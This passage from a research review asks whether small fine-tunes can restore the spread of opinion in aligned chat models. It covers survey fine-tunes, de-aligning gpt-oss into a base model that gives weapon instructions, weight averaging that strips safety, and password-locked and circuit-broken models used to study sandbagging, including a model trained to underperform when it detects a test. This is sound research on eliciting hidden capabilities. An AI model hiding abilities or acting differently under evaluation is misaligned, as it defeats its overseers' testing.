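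Jo then tested whether training on one subject helps with others, using additional Pew surveys, mostly from 2016 to 2019, on eight subjects such as religion, gender and technology. Training on one subject improved the match on the others in virtually every combination. The largest gains came from training on COVID-19 or politics and testing on trust in institutions, and from training on technology companies and testing on the culture around technology.

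These pairs are plausibly related, which suggests the model drew on real links between opinions. But flatter answers would help on every subject, including unrelated ones, and Jo did not subtract that effect. The uneven gains are better evidence, but they could also arise if the untuned model was more overconfident about some subjects than others.

Results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also suggest general flattening. On almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo shows, the fine-tuned model was less accurate and spread its probability more widely across the answer letters. Training on opinion percentages had apparently lowered the model's confidence even on questions with one right answer.

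The opinion fine-tune changed little outside multiple-choice questions. Jo drew 100 answers to each of eight open questions, including what the model thinks about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and found no discernible difference from the untuned model. Fine-tuning can thus bring a model's survey answers much closer to the public's without changing its conversation. This is the study's most important result for anyone who wants varied opinions in ordinary use.

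All of these results come from one small model in a single-author workshop paper, and the averages have no margins of error. The work is a useful pilot study, but larger chat models might behave differently.

### Fewer than a thousand examples

A second experiment in Jo's paper used about 870 training questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as "Besides books, name something people read." These questions were not about opinions, and the same chat model had to write out its answers in words.

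The improvement was modest. On test questions, the average total variation distance fell from 0.74 to 0.67. The share of questions for which the model produced none of the real answers fell from about 30 percent to about 20 percent.

This fine-tune also damaged the model's creative writing. About one in three short stories broke off early, and the model regularly left out the punchlines of jokes. Jo suggests that the model had learned to stop after a few words, as the training answers do. The jokes it started were more varied than before, so a measure that counted only different answers would have missed the loss of quality.

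Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, got larger effects from even less data, on simpler tasks. For each of three chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, they trained a rank-4 LoRA, less than 0.1 percent of the model's parameters, for at most 50 steps. In one task, the model had to pick a random number from 1 to 10, and the training data was one prompt with ten equally likely answers. The entropy of Llama-2-13B's answers rose from 1.5 to 3.3 bits, out of a maximum of 3.32.

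The other task was to pick a random first name, with a sample of 200 American baby names as the target. In 1,000 tries, Llama-2 produced 129 different names before training and 490 afterwards. A real sample of the same size contained 714. Most of the names the tuned models produced were not among the 200 in the training data, so the models must have learned them earlier. At least for names, a very small fine-tune brought out knowledge that the chat models had hardly used.

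The effect carried over to other tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained models on five kinds of random choice, such as picking a country, a fruit or a date, and tested them on a sixth. Entropy rose in all three models whichever kind was left out of training, though for countries and fruits it stayed well below the level reached by training on those tasks directly. The models' general writing and reasoning scores did not change substantially.

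But more varied answers were not always more accurate. The researchers asked the tuned Llama-2 for 1,000 short biographies of fictional people, a task it had not been fine-tuned on. The name Evelyn appeared 11 times, down from 284 before tuning, but 762 of the characters were still women, down from 966. If a small fine-tune on opinions worked the same way, a chat model might name many more positions, but not in proportion to how many people hold them.

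Base models aren't necessarily good at such tasks either. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-2, a base model, gives far from uniform results when completing a sentence about rolling a 20-sided die. They didn't compare each chat model with its own base version, so some of the improvement from fine-tuning may go beyond restoring what alignment training removed.

None of these five studies trained a chat model on a few hundred opinion questions and compared it with its base version. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) does cite a study of prompting and fine-tuning for survey simulation with limited human data. Of the experiments described here, Cao and colleagues' run on 6,841 examples is the smallest fine-tune for which the gap recovered on opinions is known.

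### The fine-tunes side by side

| Study | Starting weights | Training examples | Parameters trained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorensen and colleagues, full data | Chat, 8 to 14 billion parameters | 38,800 sequences | Probably all | 110% |
| Sorensen and colleagues, small run | Base, same models | 3,900 sequences | Probably all | Not applicable |
| Suh and colleagues | Chat, 7 billion | About 70,000, from 3,229 questions | 4.2 million (rank-8 LoRA) | 147% on OpinionQA, 133% on the General Social Survey |
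| Cao and colleagues | Chat, 8 billion | 6,841, from 150 questions | A LoRA | 113% on new questions |
| Jo, opinions | Chat, 1 billion | About 1,054 questions | Not stated | No base model tested |
| Jo, game show | Chat, 1 billion | About 870 questions | Not stated | No base model tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chat, 7 to 13 billion | 10 numbers or 200 names | Under 0.1% (rank-4 LoRA) | No matching base models tested |

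## Turning a chat model back towards its base model

When fine-tuning on survey answers restores variety in a chat model's opinions, the variety may have come from those answers. One way to avoid this is to train the model on ordinary text that wasn't chosen for the opinions in it, until the model writes like its base model. If its opinions then become varied again, the variety probably didn't come from the training text.

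### How Jack Morris made gpt-oss-20b-base

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, its first language models with public weights since 2019. Both had been through alignment training, which included learning to reason in writing before they answer. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published gpt-oss-20b-base, a version of the smaller model that continues whatever text a user types.

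According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025), Morris first tried to get this behavior with clever prompts, which didn't work. He changed his approach after talking with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. If alignment training had left most of the pretrained knowledge in the weights, a very small change should restore the old behavior, and a low-rank update keeps the change small. Morris also wanted training text that looked like pretraining text, so that the model would learn nothing new and only start writing freely again.

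Morris used documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, without a chat template. The model's Hugging Face page, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, lists the settings. He trained a rank-16 LoRA on the feed-forward (MLP) layers at positions 7, 15 and 23. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card lists 24 layers, so he left the other 21 unchanged. The adapter had 60,162,048 parameters, or 0.3 percent of the model's 20,974,919,232. Training ran for 1,500 steps of 16 sequences, or 24,000 sequences in total, roughly in line with the 20,000 documents that VentureBeat reports.

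The run trained few parameters but used considerable compute. It took four days on eight H200s (large data-center GPUs), or 4 × 24 × 8 = 768 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,300 at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. Spectrum Tuning took 64 to 120 GPU-hours per model, although it probably trained every weight.

Necessary arithmetic probably took up only a small part of the 768 hours. The sequences had at most 8,192 tokens each, so the run processed no more than 197 million tokens. The model is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 3.6 billion. Even full fine-tuning would need only about six operations per active parameter per token, which comes to roughly 6 GPU-hours at 200 trillion operations per second. Morris told VentureBeat that the software he used crashed often, and he wrote his own code to save progress frequently and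 skip batches that might have run out of memory. Someone with better software could perhaps repeat the run in far less GPU time.

The run also used a lot of data. At about one bit per token, 197 million tokens would hold some 38,000 times as much information as the survey percentages for 300 questions. Most web pages are much shorter than 8,192 tokens, so the true figure is lower, but the data still held far more than enough information to teach the model something. Any argument that it didn't has to rest on what the documents contained. A random sample of web pages includes some people's opinions, but probably very few poll results.

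### What came back and what remained

The sample outputs on the Hugging Face page look like web text. The model continued "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the president of Peru and the number of ounces in a pound, in the style of a quiz. It continued "Hello!" as a reader's comment on an article about the cannabis industry in Florida. Morris also found that the model would give instructions that OpenAI's version refuses to give, such as how to build a weapon.

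In his most useful test for the question of suppression, the model reproduced three of six book excerpts word for word. A model can't guess a long passage of a particular book, and the 24,000 web pages used for fine-tuning are unlikely to have included those passages, so the text was probably in the weights already. But the test is tiny, and without the original model's score on the same excerpts, it doesn't show how much of this memory the fine-tune unlocked. Remembering a passage is also quite different from answering a contested question in the proportions a population would.

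Some assistant behavior remained. When Morris wrote a prompt as an exchange between a human and an assistant, the model sometimes replied like a polite chatbot. This isn't necessarily a trace of alignment training, since a true base model may have been trained on many such exchanges from the internet and could imitate them. The model could also still do reasoning tasks, though somewhat less well, when prompted with OpenAI's own chat template. This is stronger evidence, because a base model that had never been trained on that template wouldn't have learned to respond to it that way.

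An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, suggested an explanation that fits both observations. In the commenter's view, alignment training teaches a model how an assistant behaves and gives it a strong tendency to treat every prompt as part of a conversation with an assistant, and Morris removed only the tendency. If so, the model might give varied opinions when it continues a web page and narrow ones when a user asks through the chat template.

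Nobody seems to have published the model's results on an opinion survey. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists only scores from a Polish-language leaderboard on its *gpt-oss-20b-base* page.

Even with survey results, nobody outside OpenAI could calculate the share of the gap recovered, because OpenAI did not release the base model. After criticism online, Morris said that he had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error" and was not claiming to have recovered its weights. The distinction is sound, because different weights can produce nearly the same probabilities. But the size of the error is unknown, and it could be larger for opinions than for general text. Training on FineWeb moves a model towards FineWeb's distribution, which may differ from that of OpenAI's pretraining data.

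Testing a chat model whose base model is public would settle much of this. For example, a researcher could train Gemma-3-12B's chat version on FineWeb and measure how far its GlobalOpinionQA answers move towards the base version's, with and without the chat template. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to try the method on non-reasoning chat models such as Alibaba's Qwen. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published such a comparison.

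### Elasticity

Morris's design assumes that a chat model is easy to push back towards its base model. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models in general have this property, and calls it *elasticity*. A model is elastic if, after alignment training, a simple procedure and a dataset much smaller than the alignment dataset can return it to within a fixed distance of its earlier behavior.

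Their theory treats training as data compression. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits, so training on several datasets is like compressing them all with one program. Call the pretraining data D₁ and the much smaller alignment data D₂, then add a little new data, D₃. As D₃ grows, the program compresses both of the older datasets less well, but not equally:

rate of worsening on D₂ ≈ k × rate of worsening on D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

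The relation holds up to a constant factor. If there is a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data gets worse roughly a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to two springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring, which stretches less under the same force.

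The proof assumes that the data follow a Pareto distribution, which the researchers name as its main theoretical limitation. It also assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, and a model can forget what it learned first. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect elasticity in real chat models but doesn't prove that they have it.

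Ji and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they fine-tuned base models from the Llama family on an instruction dataset and saved three versions during training. They then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and earlier versions on later versions' answers. Training back towards the earlier version gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on the Alpaca dataset, the loss was 0.167 from the last version back to the first and 0.235 in the other direction. In another comparison, the difference was only 0.0002. The two directions also use different answers as targets, and one set may be easier to predict.

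The second experiment bears more directly on how few examples are enough. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and measured how often the models still wrote positive text. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers. Models with more positive or safe training started out better, but they fell faster after a small amount of opposite training, before the decline slowed, and ended up worse. Larger models and models with more pretraining also fell faster at first. Ji and colleagues call the fast early fall *rebound*, and think the decline later slows because the model is close to its pretrained state again.

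A few hundred examples can therefore undo much of a light fine-tune. It is less certain that the models were returning to their old behavior, because training on negative reviews pushes any model towards negativity. A pull back to a common starting point would explain the faster fall, but it doesn't obviously explain why the most heavily trained models finished lowest. The theorem doesn't explain this either. In the spring analogy, a larger alignment dataset is a stiffer spring, which seems to predict that more alignment training makes a model harder to push back. The results don't strictly contradict the theorem, because it compares two datasets within one model rather than two models, but rebound still lacks a clear theoretical basis.

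Neither experiment measured the spread of opinions. If elasticity applies to opinions, many kinds of further training should restore some variety, and a researcher who trains on survey answers can't credit all of the improvement to those answers. But further training doesn't always restore variety, since Jo's fine-tune on OpinionQA left a small chat model's answers to open questions about as uniform as before.

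The choice of examples may matter as much as their number. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links the pull back towards pretraining to examples with large gradients, whose targets differ greatly from the aligned model's predictions. The invented chat model from the education question puts 97 percent on "a top priority", so an example with that answer would barely change its weights, while one with any of the other three answers would change them a lot. A few hundred examples with plenty of minority answers might therefore achieve more than a larger set in which most answers match the model's.

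### Averaging base and chat weights

If the base model is public, a developer can move a chat model towards it without any training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed the two sets of weights. In its simplest form, which *EpiCaR* (2026) uses as a baseline for its own calibration method, the mixture is

θ_mixed = (1 − λ) θ_base + λ θ_chat

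where θ stands for all of a model's weights. Setting λ to 0 gives the base model and setting it to 1 gives the chat model. Hu and colleagues mostly used a variant that follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line, and found similar patterns with both. The mixing needs no training examples and no GPU.

They mainly measured calibration on questions with right answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, alignment training raised average confidence from around 40 percent to over 90 percent without a matching gain in accuracy. The table shows the effect of mixing for Gemma-3-12B. The accuracy and calibration columns come from MMLU-Pro, a general test with up to ten options per question, and the fourth column applies the gap-recovered formula to calibration error.

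| λ | Accuracy | Calibration error | Gap recovered | Instructions followed | Safety score (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 100% | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 71% | 35.5% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 53% | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 36% | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 20% | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (chat) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 0% | 77.1% | 86.4 |

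The halfway mixture is more accurate than either parent and recovers about half of the lost calibration, but it follows far fewer instructions than the chat model. A mixture with only 10 percent of the base model recovers a fifth of the lost calibration and scores less than one point lower than the chat model on instruction following. But its safety score, which measures how well a model avoids toxic text, falls by 28 points, about two thirds of the way to the base model's score.

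In Hu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B, all nine mixtures score between 57.8 and 59.3 on the toxicity test, slightly below the public base model's 60.3. These figures don't quite support their claim that no mixture is less safe than the base model, though the differences may be noise. Even a small share of base weights removed nearly all of the safety that the test measures, so anyone who restores variety this way would have to check whether other base-model behaviour has returned too.

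Calibration on factual questions is related to variety of opinion but doesn't guarantee it, since a model can be suitably unsure about chemistry and still give only one view on school budgets. Two of the tests come closer to measuring varied opinion. On NoveltyBench, which counts the distinct ideas in a model's answers to open-ended prompts, some mixtures of Gemma-3-12B gave useful answers that were more varied than the chat model's. SimBench combines 20 datasets from the social and behavioral sciences and tests how well a model predicts the spread of a group's responses. The best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the chat model and 7.7 for the base model.

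That result is hard to call restoration, because the base model was by far the worst of the three. The mixture seems to have combined something from each of the other two models. It also beat the chat model by only 2.2 points, and picking the best of several mixtures by their scores on the same test tends to exaggerate such a gain.

Other researchers have used the same path between base and chat weights for different purposes. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues gradually weakened instruction tuning to study how well models learn from examples in the prompt, an ability that instruction tuning can damage. Jang and colleagues also followed this path in their experiment with fractions of the weight difference. When Hu and colleagues went further past the chat model, raising λ from 1.1 to 2, instruction following fell from 75.4 to 10.3 percent and calibration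 worsened.

Averaging takes the least compute of these methods, but it can't show whether alignment training suppressed an ability or erased it. Because it mixes the base model's weights back into the chat model, it could restore an ability that the chat model had lost completely. Training on web text uses only the chat model's weights. Applying both methods to the same Gemma or Qwen model and testing each result on survey questions would show how much of the lost variety could be recovered without the base model's weights.

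## Password-locked models as a test with a known answer

With an ordinary chat model, nobody can check whether fine-tuning brought out varied opinions already in the weights or taught them again. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding a skill in a model themselves. A *password-locked model* performs a task well when the prompt contains a particular password and badly when it doesn't. Its makers know the skill is there because the model shows it when given the password. They can then fine-tune the model on prompts without the password and count how many examples it takes to bring the skill out.

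*Password-locked models*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives two reasons to study such models. They can be used to test how well evaluations work on models that "aren't trying", and to find out how well an organization could hide what its models can do. Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models to test fine-tuning. They hid skills such as solving mathematics problems, where there are right answers, so their results apply to opinions only by analogy.

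### How to lock a model

Locking needs a source of strong answers and a source of weak ones. The strong answers usually come from the large model that will carry the lock, and the weak ones from a much smaller model. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the task's problems into four sets: 10 percent to train the weak model, 40 percent for locking, 30 percent for unlocking and 20 percent for testing.
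2. Fine-tune the small model to imitate the strong answers. It stays much worse at the task, but it does at least attempt it.
3. Collect one strong and one weak answer to every locking problem.
4. Fine-tune the large model on both. The strong answers follow prompts with the password before and after the problem, and the weak answers follow prompts without it.
5. Fine-tune the locked model on a small number of good answers, without the password, and test it on the problems set aside for testing.

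The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four fifths of the weak examples had a wrong password in the prompt, such as a string of chess moves or a remark about swordfish, and the rest had none. The model therefore had to learn that one sentence rather than treat any odd addition as the password.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Strong answers | Weak model |
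|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | The same model, fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions | Pythia-1B |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | The same model | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | The same model, fine-tuned on reference explanations and then on ratings | Pythia-1B |
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | The correct letters | Pythia-7B |

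The score is the share of test problems a model gets right with greedy decoding, averaged over three runs.

Ordinary prompting did not unlock the models. On MATH, the model stayed as weak as before when given up to ten worked examples, paraphrases of the password, or two well-known tricks for getting past refusals. Only prompts that repeated the password almost exactly restored the skill. The models weren't built to withstand every possible prompt, but a user without the password would probably have concluded that they lacked the skill.

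### One demonstration or several hundred

Greenblatt and colleagues found that on tasks with long written answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Going from 4 demonstrations to 512 added little. One solved programming problem can't teach a 7-billion-parameter model to solve about 770 different test problems, so the example must have brought out a skill the model already had. The argument that a fine-tune was too small to have taught the ability is strongest in cases like this.

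"One demonstration" describes the amount of data, not the amount of training. The model saw that demonstration 256, 512 or 1,024 times, and Greenblatt and colleagues reported whichever number gave the best average score on the test problems, which slightly inflates the results. They also trained all of the model's weights rather than a LoRA. The run with one example used no less compute than one with 64, since both showed the model between 256 and 1,024 sequences. Each run on the long-answer tasks took about one GPU-hour, most of it spent on testing.

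MMLU was the exception, where recovering most of the performance took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that because a single letter carries far less information than a whole solution and is easier to memorize, a model can fit a handful of multiple-choice examples perfectly without changing how it answers other questions. They also unlocked the multiple-choice model at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the others, which may account for part of the difference.

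On the code explanations, fine-tuning on good reference explanations never brought the model up to the level it showed with the password. Fine-tuning on samples from the strong model closed the gap. Fine-tuning therefore restores a skill most fully when the demonstrations resemble what the model already does with the password. For a chat model, the closest equivalent would be its base model's answers, which might restore variety with fewer examples than real survey percentages would.

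The locked models recovered less of their ability when the demonstrations were worse. Training on answers from Llama-7B, a model of middling ability, raised them above Llama-7B's own level, but they often remained far below the level they reached with the password.

### Examples from one subject

Training on one subject can't teach a model the facts of another, so testing across subjects separates elicitation from teaching better than counting examples does. Greenblatt and colleagues divided MMLU into four groups: science and technology, biology and medicine, law and business, and everything else. They trained a locked model on 512 questions from one group and tested it on all four. They did the same with branches and difficulty levels of mathematics, and with a model locked on both code and mathematics.

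Training on one subject usually recovered as much as training on a mixture of all of them. On MMLU the result depended on which group the examples came from, but 512 law questions still recovered knowledge of biology. The transfer held even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were initially weaker. It was strong with as few as 4 mathematics demonstrations or 16 multiple-choice questions.

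The lock also spread between subjects. When the researchers left one subject out of the locking data, the model still gave weak answers on it, and examples from that subject unlocked the model no faster than usual. They suggest that "give the true answer" is a more natural rule for the model than "give the true answer in biology", so training switches the general rule on or off.

Opinions may not have a general rule of this kind. "Answer as the public would" might be one, but the transfer between survey subjects in Jo's experiment could also come from the model spreading probability more evenly across the answer options. That change alone can't raise a biology score.

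### Rewards instead of demonstrations

When nobody can supply good answers but someone can recognize them, researchers can use reinforcement learning instead. In the simplest version, the locked model wrote 640 solutions, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill on code and code explanations when some of the weak answers were right. On mathematics, the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, whose answers were so rarely correct that training had little to reinforce and recovered much less of the skill. A model locked to produce random tokens could not recover at all.

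All of these models had the skill, so the failures came from the answers they gave at the start of training and aren't evidence about what the weights contained. A chat model that expresses each minority opinion 1 percent of the time would produce some of them in 640 attempts, so exploration is a smaller obstacle for opinions than the lack of a correct answer to reward.

### Recovery from bad examples

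As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on a few of the weak model's answers. Correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks, even though the locked models already gave answers like these without the password. Poor answers can't have taught the models to give better ones, so the training must have weakened the password lock.

If almost any training weakens a lock, part of the recovery from good demonstrations comes from the disturbance of training rather than from their content. The number of examples needed then depends partly on how fragile the lock is, which makes it harder to use that number as a measure of what the model was missing. In these experiments the effect was small compared with that of good demonstrations. It was also strongest with four times as many passes through the data as in the main runs, so it explains only a little of the main result.

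The researchers first locked the MMLU model on *soft labels*, which are probabilities for each option instead of one correct letter. Training on weak answers opened that lock much more readily, so they switched to correct letters to get a firmer one. Survey percentages are also soft labels, so a lock on a spread of opinion may open just as readily.

The same check could be very useful on a real chat model. If fine-tuning the model on its own narrow answers brings minority views back in the right order, the information about those views must already have been in the model, because the examples contained none. A general flattening of the probabilities would be much weaker evidence, because a disturbance could cause that in any model.

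### How deep the lock goes

All of the locks described so far were added to a model that had finished pretraining. The wrappers that Jain and colleagues found suggest that fine-tuning may make only shallow changes, and shallow locks would be easy to undo. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, on an artificial task. Each problem gives four digits and a list of functions drawn from a set of 32 simple ones, and the model must apply the listed functions to the digits in order. For example, it might apply function 3 to 1 6 1 8 to get 0 9 0 7, then function 5 to get 0 0 7 9. The weak answers treat half of the functions as if they did nothing.

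Some of these models learned to do the task well before they were locked, while others were locked from the first training step. Unlocking the second group to the same extent took 2 to 4 times as much data. Among the models locked later, those locked with more examples were also harder to unlock. But every model was unlocked without a large number of demonstrations.

Alignment training also comes after pretraining, so in that respect a chat model resembles the easier group. But alignment involves far more training than most locks do. If the number of examples needed to unlock a model grows with the amount of data used to lock it, a chat model might need many more examples than a password-locked one, even if its varied opinions are just as intact. Failing to restore them with 300 examples would then be weak evidence that alignment training had erased them.

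### A lock that fine-tuning may not open

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tried to make the lock harder to break. They started with a password-locked model and added *circuit-breaking*, a kind of training that acts on the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which uses the same two kinds of model, the difference is that a missing password changes a circuit-broken model's internal representations as well as its output.

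Hofstätter and colleagues then tried to bring the skills back with prompts, fine-tuning and *steering*, which changes the model's activations while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompts could bring out the true ability of both kinds of model, but steering could not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. They recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

In a follow-up, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) used school science questions to build password locks into eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy was 77 to 98 percentage points lower without the password. Fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 percent of that gap on all eleven models, but at most 19 percent on a circuit-broken model that the researchers also built.

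That model still had the skill. With the password, its accuracy was within 4 points of the original model's, and removing the small adapter that contained the circuit-breaking changes restored the ordinary password lock. Le and colleagues describe the skill as "gated, not destroyed". Fine-tuning can therefore fail to bring out an ability that the model certainly has.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that fine-tuning does work on circuit-broken models. But the two teams built their models separately, and the successful fine-tune was on code while the failed one was on multiple-choice questions. The failed attempt might also have succeeded with a different learning rate or more examples. The safest conclusion is that circuit-broken models vary in how well they withstand fine-tuning.

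### Opening a lock without training

Le and colleagues' main interest was a different way of opening the ordinary locks, and it gives unusually direct evidence of what a locked model holds. They recorded a model's activations on about 40 pairs of prompts, one of each pair with the password and one without. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction *v* in the space of activations. During a later run without the password, they replaced each activation *h* with

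h′ = h − (h·v)v + t\*v

where *v* has length one and *t\** is the typical position along *v* when the password is present. The edit leaves everything else about the activation alone. They made it at five layers, which a search procedure chose.

This recovered 94 to 101 percent of the gap on all eleven models. The edit is identical for every question, so it can't supply any answers. Two pairs of prompts were enough to find a direction that recovered 97 percent of the gap.

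The lock turned out to have a threshold. In one model, the position along *v* was −28 without the password and +68 with it. Moving it gradually from one to the other had almost no effect until about 61 percent of the way, when accuracy jumped. A modest push in the right direction would fall short of the threshold, which may be why Hofstätter and colleagues' steering failed. On two of the password-locked models they had released, the edit recovered 94 and 99 percent, but on a third it recovered only 44 percent.

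If the same holds for MMLU, the model already had the knowledge before fine-tuning on the few hundred examples it needed there. Finding the right values for a few numbers might have been enough to unlock it, and training on single-letter answers is a slow way to find them.

The method is harder to use on real models because finding the direction requires examples of the model behaving well. A version that never used the password recovered only about 28 percent of the hidden performance on a test of hazardous knowledge. Chat models have no known password that would produce the varied answers for comparison. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* uses a *prefill* for this purpose, writing the opening of the model's answer for it, and reports that this recovers part of a locked skill.

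The direction also depends on how the model came to hide its skill. Le and colleagues hid skills with a prompt instruction, a password lock or reinforcement learning, and the three directions were almost at right angles to one another. A direction that worked on skills hidden by a prompt had no effect on password locks. Alignment training might narrow opinions through a gate of its own or without any gate, and tests on password locks can't show which.

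Their reinforcement-learning models are somewhat closer to chat models, because they have no password. One learned to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test, and its accuracy fell from 85 percent to 4 percent. The edit reversed 99 percent of the drop. But when the researchers trained models the same way on freely written answers instead of single letters, the edit failed in three of four runs.

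Scoring only the answer letter also hid a failure. When Le and colleagues scored Hofstätter and colleagues' own circuit-broken model this way, the edit seemed to recover 89 percent of the gap. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the edit recovered 35 percent of the gap with coherent text. Jo's opinion fine-tune calls for the same caution, because it changed the survey answers but left the open answers mostly unchanged.

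### What carries over to opinions

A survey item looks like an MMLU item, with a question, a few options and a one-letter answer. If a chat model needed several hundred survey questions to regain its variety, that would be consistent with the MMLU result, where the skill was known to be hidden. One or two examples were enough for code, but there is no reason to expect that here. A few hundred could also be enough to teach the model a general rule for spreading its answers, so the number alone can't show whether the variety was hidden or newly learned.

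The training recipe would have to change to restore varied opinions. Repeating one correct solution hundreds of times worked because any good solution shows the model what kind of answer to give, but repeating one person's survey answer that often would teach the model to give that answer. Using more respondents helps slowly. There is a 73 percent chance that none of eight randomly chosen Americans would oppose more spending on education, so eight answers would usually leave that view out. The examples would instead need to give the percentage of people who chose each answer, and the tests could not use greedy decoding.

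A more basic difference is that password-locking keeps training the model on the skill it hides. Half of the locking examples show the strong behavior. Alignment training has no such examples to maintain the old spread of opinion, which could fade as the model learns something else. Greenblatt and colleagues raise a related concern. Their training made the hidden skill unusually prominent in the model, which may make it easier to bring out than an ability hidden by accident. The small numbers of examples in their results are therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate how many a chat model would need.

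In one variation, which is closer to the chat case, they trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English with standard notation and badly in Spanish with plain-text notation. The prompt's format served as the password, much as a chat template might. A few correct Spanish solutions were enough to restore the skill in Spanish, although the model had seen none during locking, and the reverse arrangement worked too. If the chat template were the main cause of the reduced variety in opinions, a similarly small fine-tune should restore it, though Sorensen and colleagues' results suggest that the template is at most part of the cause.

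### A locked-opinion experiment

To get a figure for opinions, a researcher can lock a spread of opinion in a model and then unlock it. Real survey results would make a poor test because the model would have learned a good deal about American opinion in pretraining, even if the researcher never taught it those results. An invented population avoids this problem. The researcher can create one from 1,500 survey questions with four options each by giving every question the percentages from some other question and assigning them to the options at random. Nothing in pretraining could then help a model guess which minority view is popular.

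The experiment needs three copies of one base model:

| Model | What it learns | Are the invented percentages in its weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | With the password, the invented percentages; without it, 97 percent on the favorite and 1 percent on each other option | Yes |
| Control | The narrow answers, with or without the password | No, it never saw them |
| Overwritten | The invented percentages first, then only the narrow answers | Unknown |

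The narrow answers show which option is the favorite but not how the other three rank. Before going further, the researcher would check that the locked model gives the right percentages with the password and the narrow answers without it.

The next step is to fine-tune each model, without the password, on the full percentages for 8, 64 or 512 questions. All three would then answer 300 questions that are not in any unlocking set. These test questions must appear in the original locking data, because nobody could work out arbitrary percentages for a new question. The experiment therefore tests whether a small fine-tune can recover hidden, memorized opinion percentages, which is narrower than recovering the general skill Greenblatt and colleagues hid.

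Divergence alone would be a misleading score. The control could easily learn from 64 examples that the most popular answer usually gets a little over half of the responses. On the education question, a model that gave the most popular answer its correct 53.8 percent and split the rest evenly would lower the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.22 to 0.06. This would close 72 percent of the gap without any information about which minority view is more common.

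A better score is how often the model puts the right option in second place. Once the favorite is known, guessing gets this right a third of the time and would rarely score above 39 percent over 300 questions. The control should stay near a third however many examples it gets. If the locked model reaches 80 percent after 64 examples, 64 examples can unlock a hidden spread. If it stays near a third even after 512, small fine-tunes can't detect hidden opinions of this kind, and a failure on a real chat model wouldn't be evidence that it lacks them.

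Locks on percentages may weaken under any fine-tuning, so the researcher should also fine-tune the locked model on its own narrow answers. Any rise in the second-place score would show how much of the unlocking comes from the disturbance of fine-tuning alone. Repeating the experiment with more locking data, or with circuit-breaking added, would show how quickly the amount of fine-tuning needed to unlock the model rises with the strength of the lock.

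The overwritten model most resembles a chat model, because its later training includes no examples of the spread. We don't know in advance whether it still holds the spread, but its result would fall somewhere between those of the locked and control models, for which we do know. If its second-place score rose as fast as the locked model's, the percentages would have survived the narrowing. If the score stayed with the control's, they would either be gone or be too hard to recover with 512 examples. Repeated runs on the locked and control models would also show how often a small fine-tune succeeds when the spread is hidden and how often it succeeds when the spread is absent. These are the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio, and for opinions they are so far guesses.

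Testing three models with three training-set sizes and three random seeds would take 27 unlocking runs. If each run takes one GPU-hour, as Greenblatt and colleagues needed for their slower tasks, the runs would cost about $80 at $3 an hour, plus the cost of building the models. A multiple-choice lock would not test conversation, so a fuller version would also lock a range of written opinions behind the password.

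## Measuring whether a fine-tune elicits or teaches

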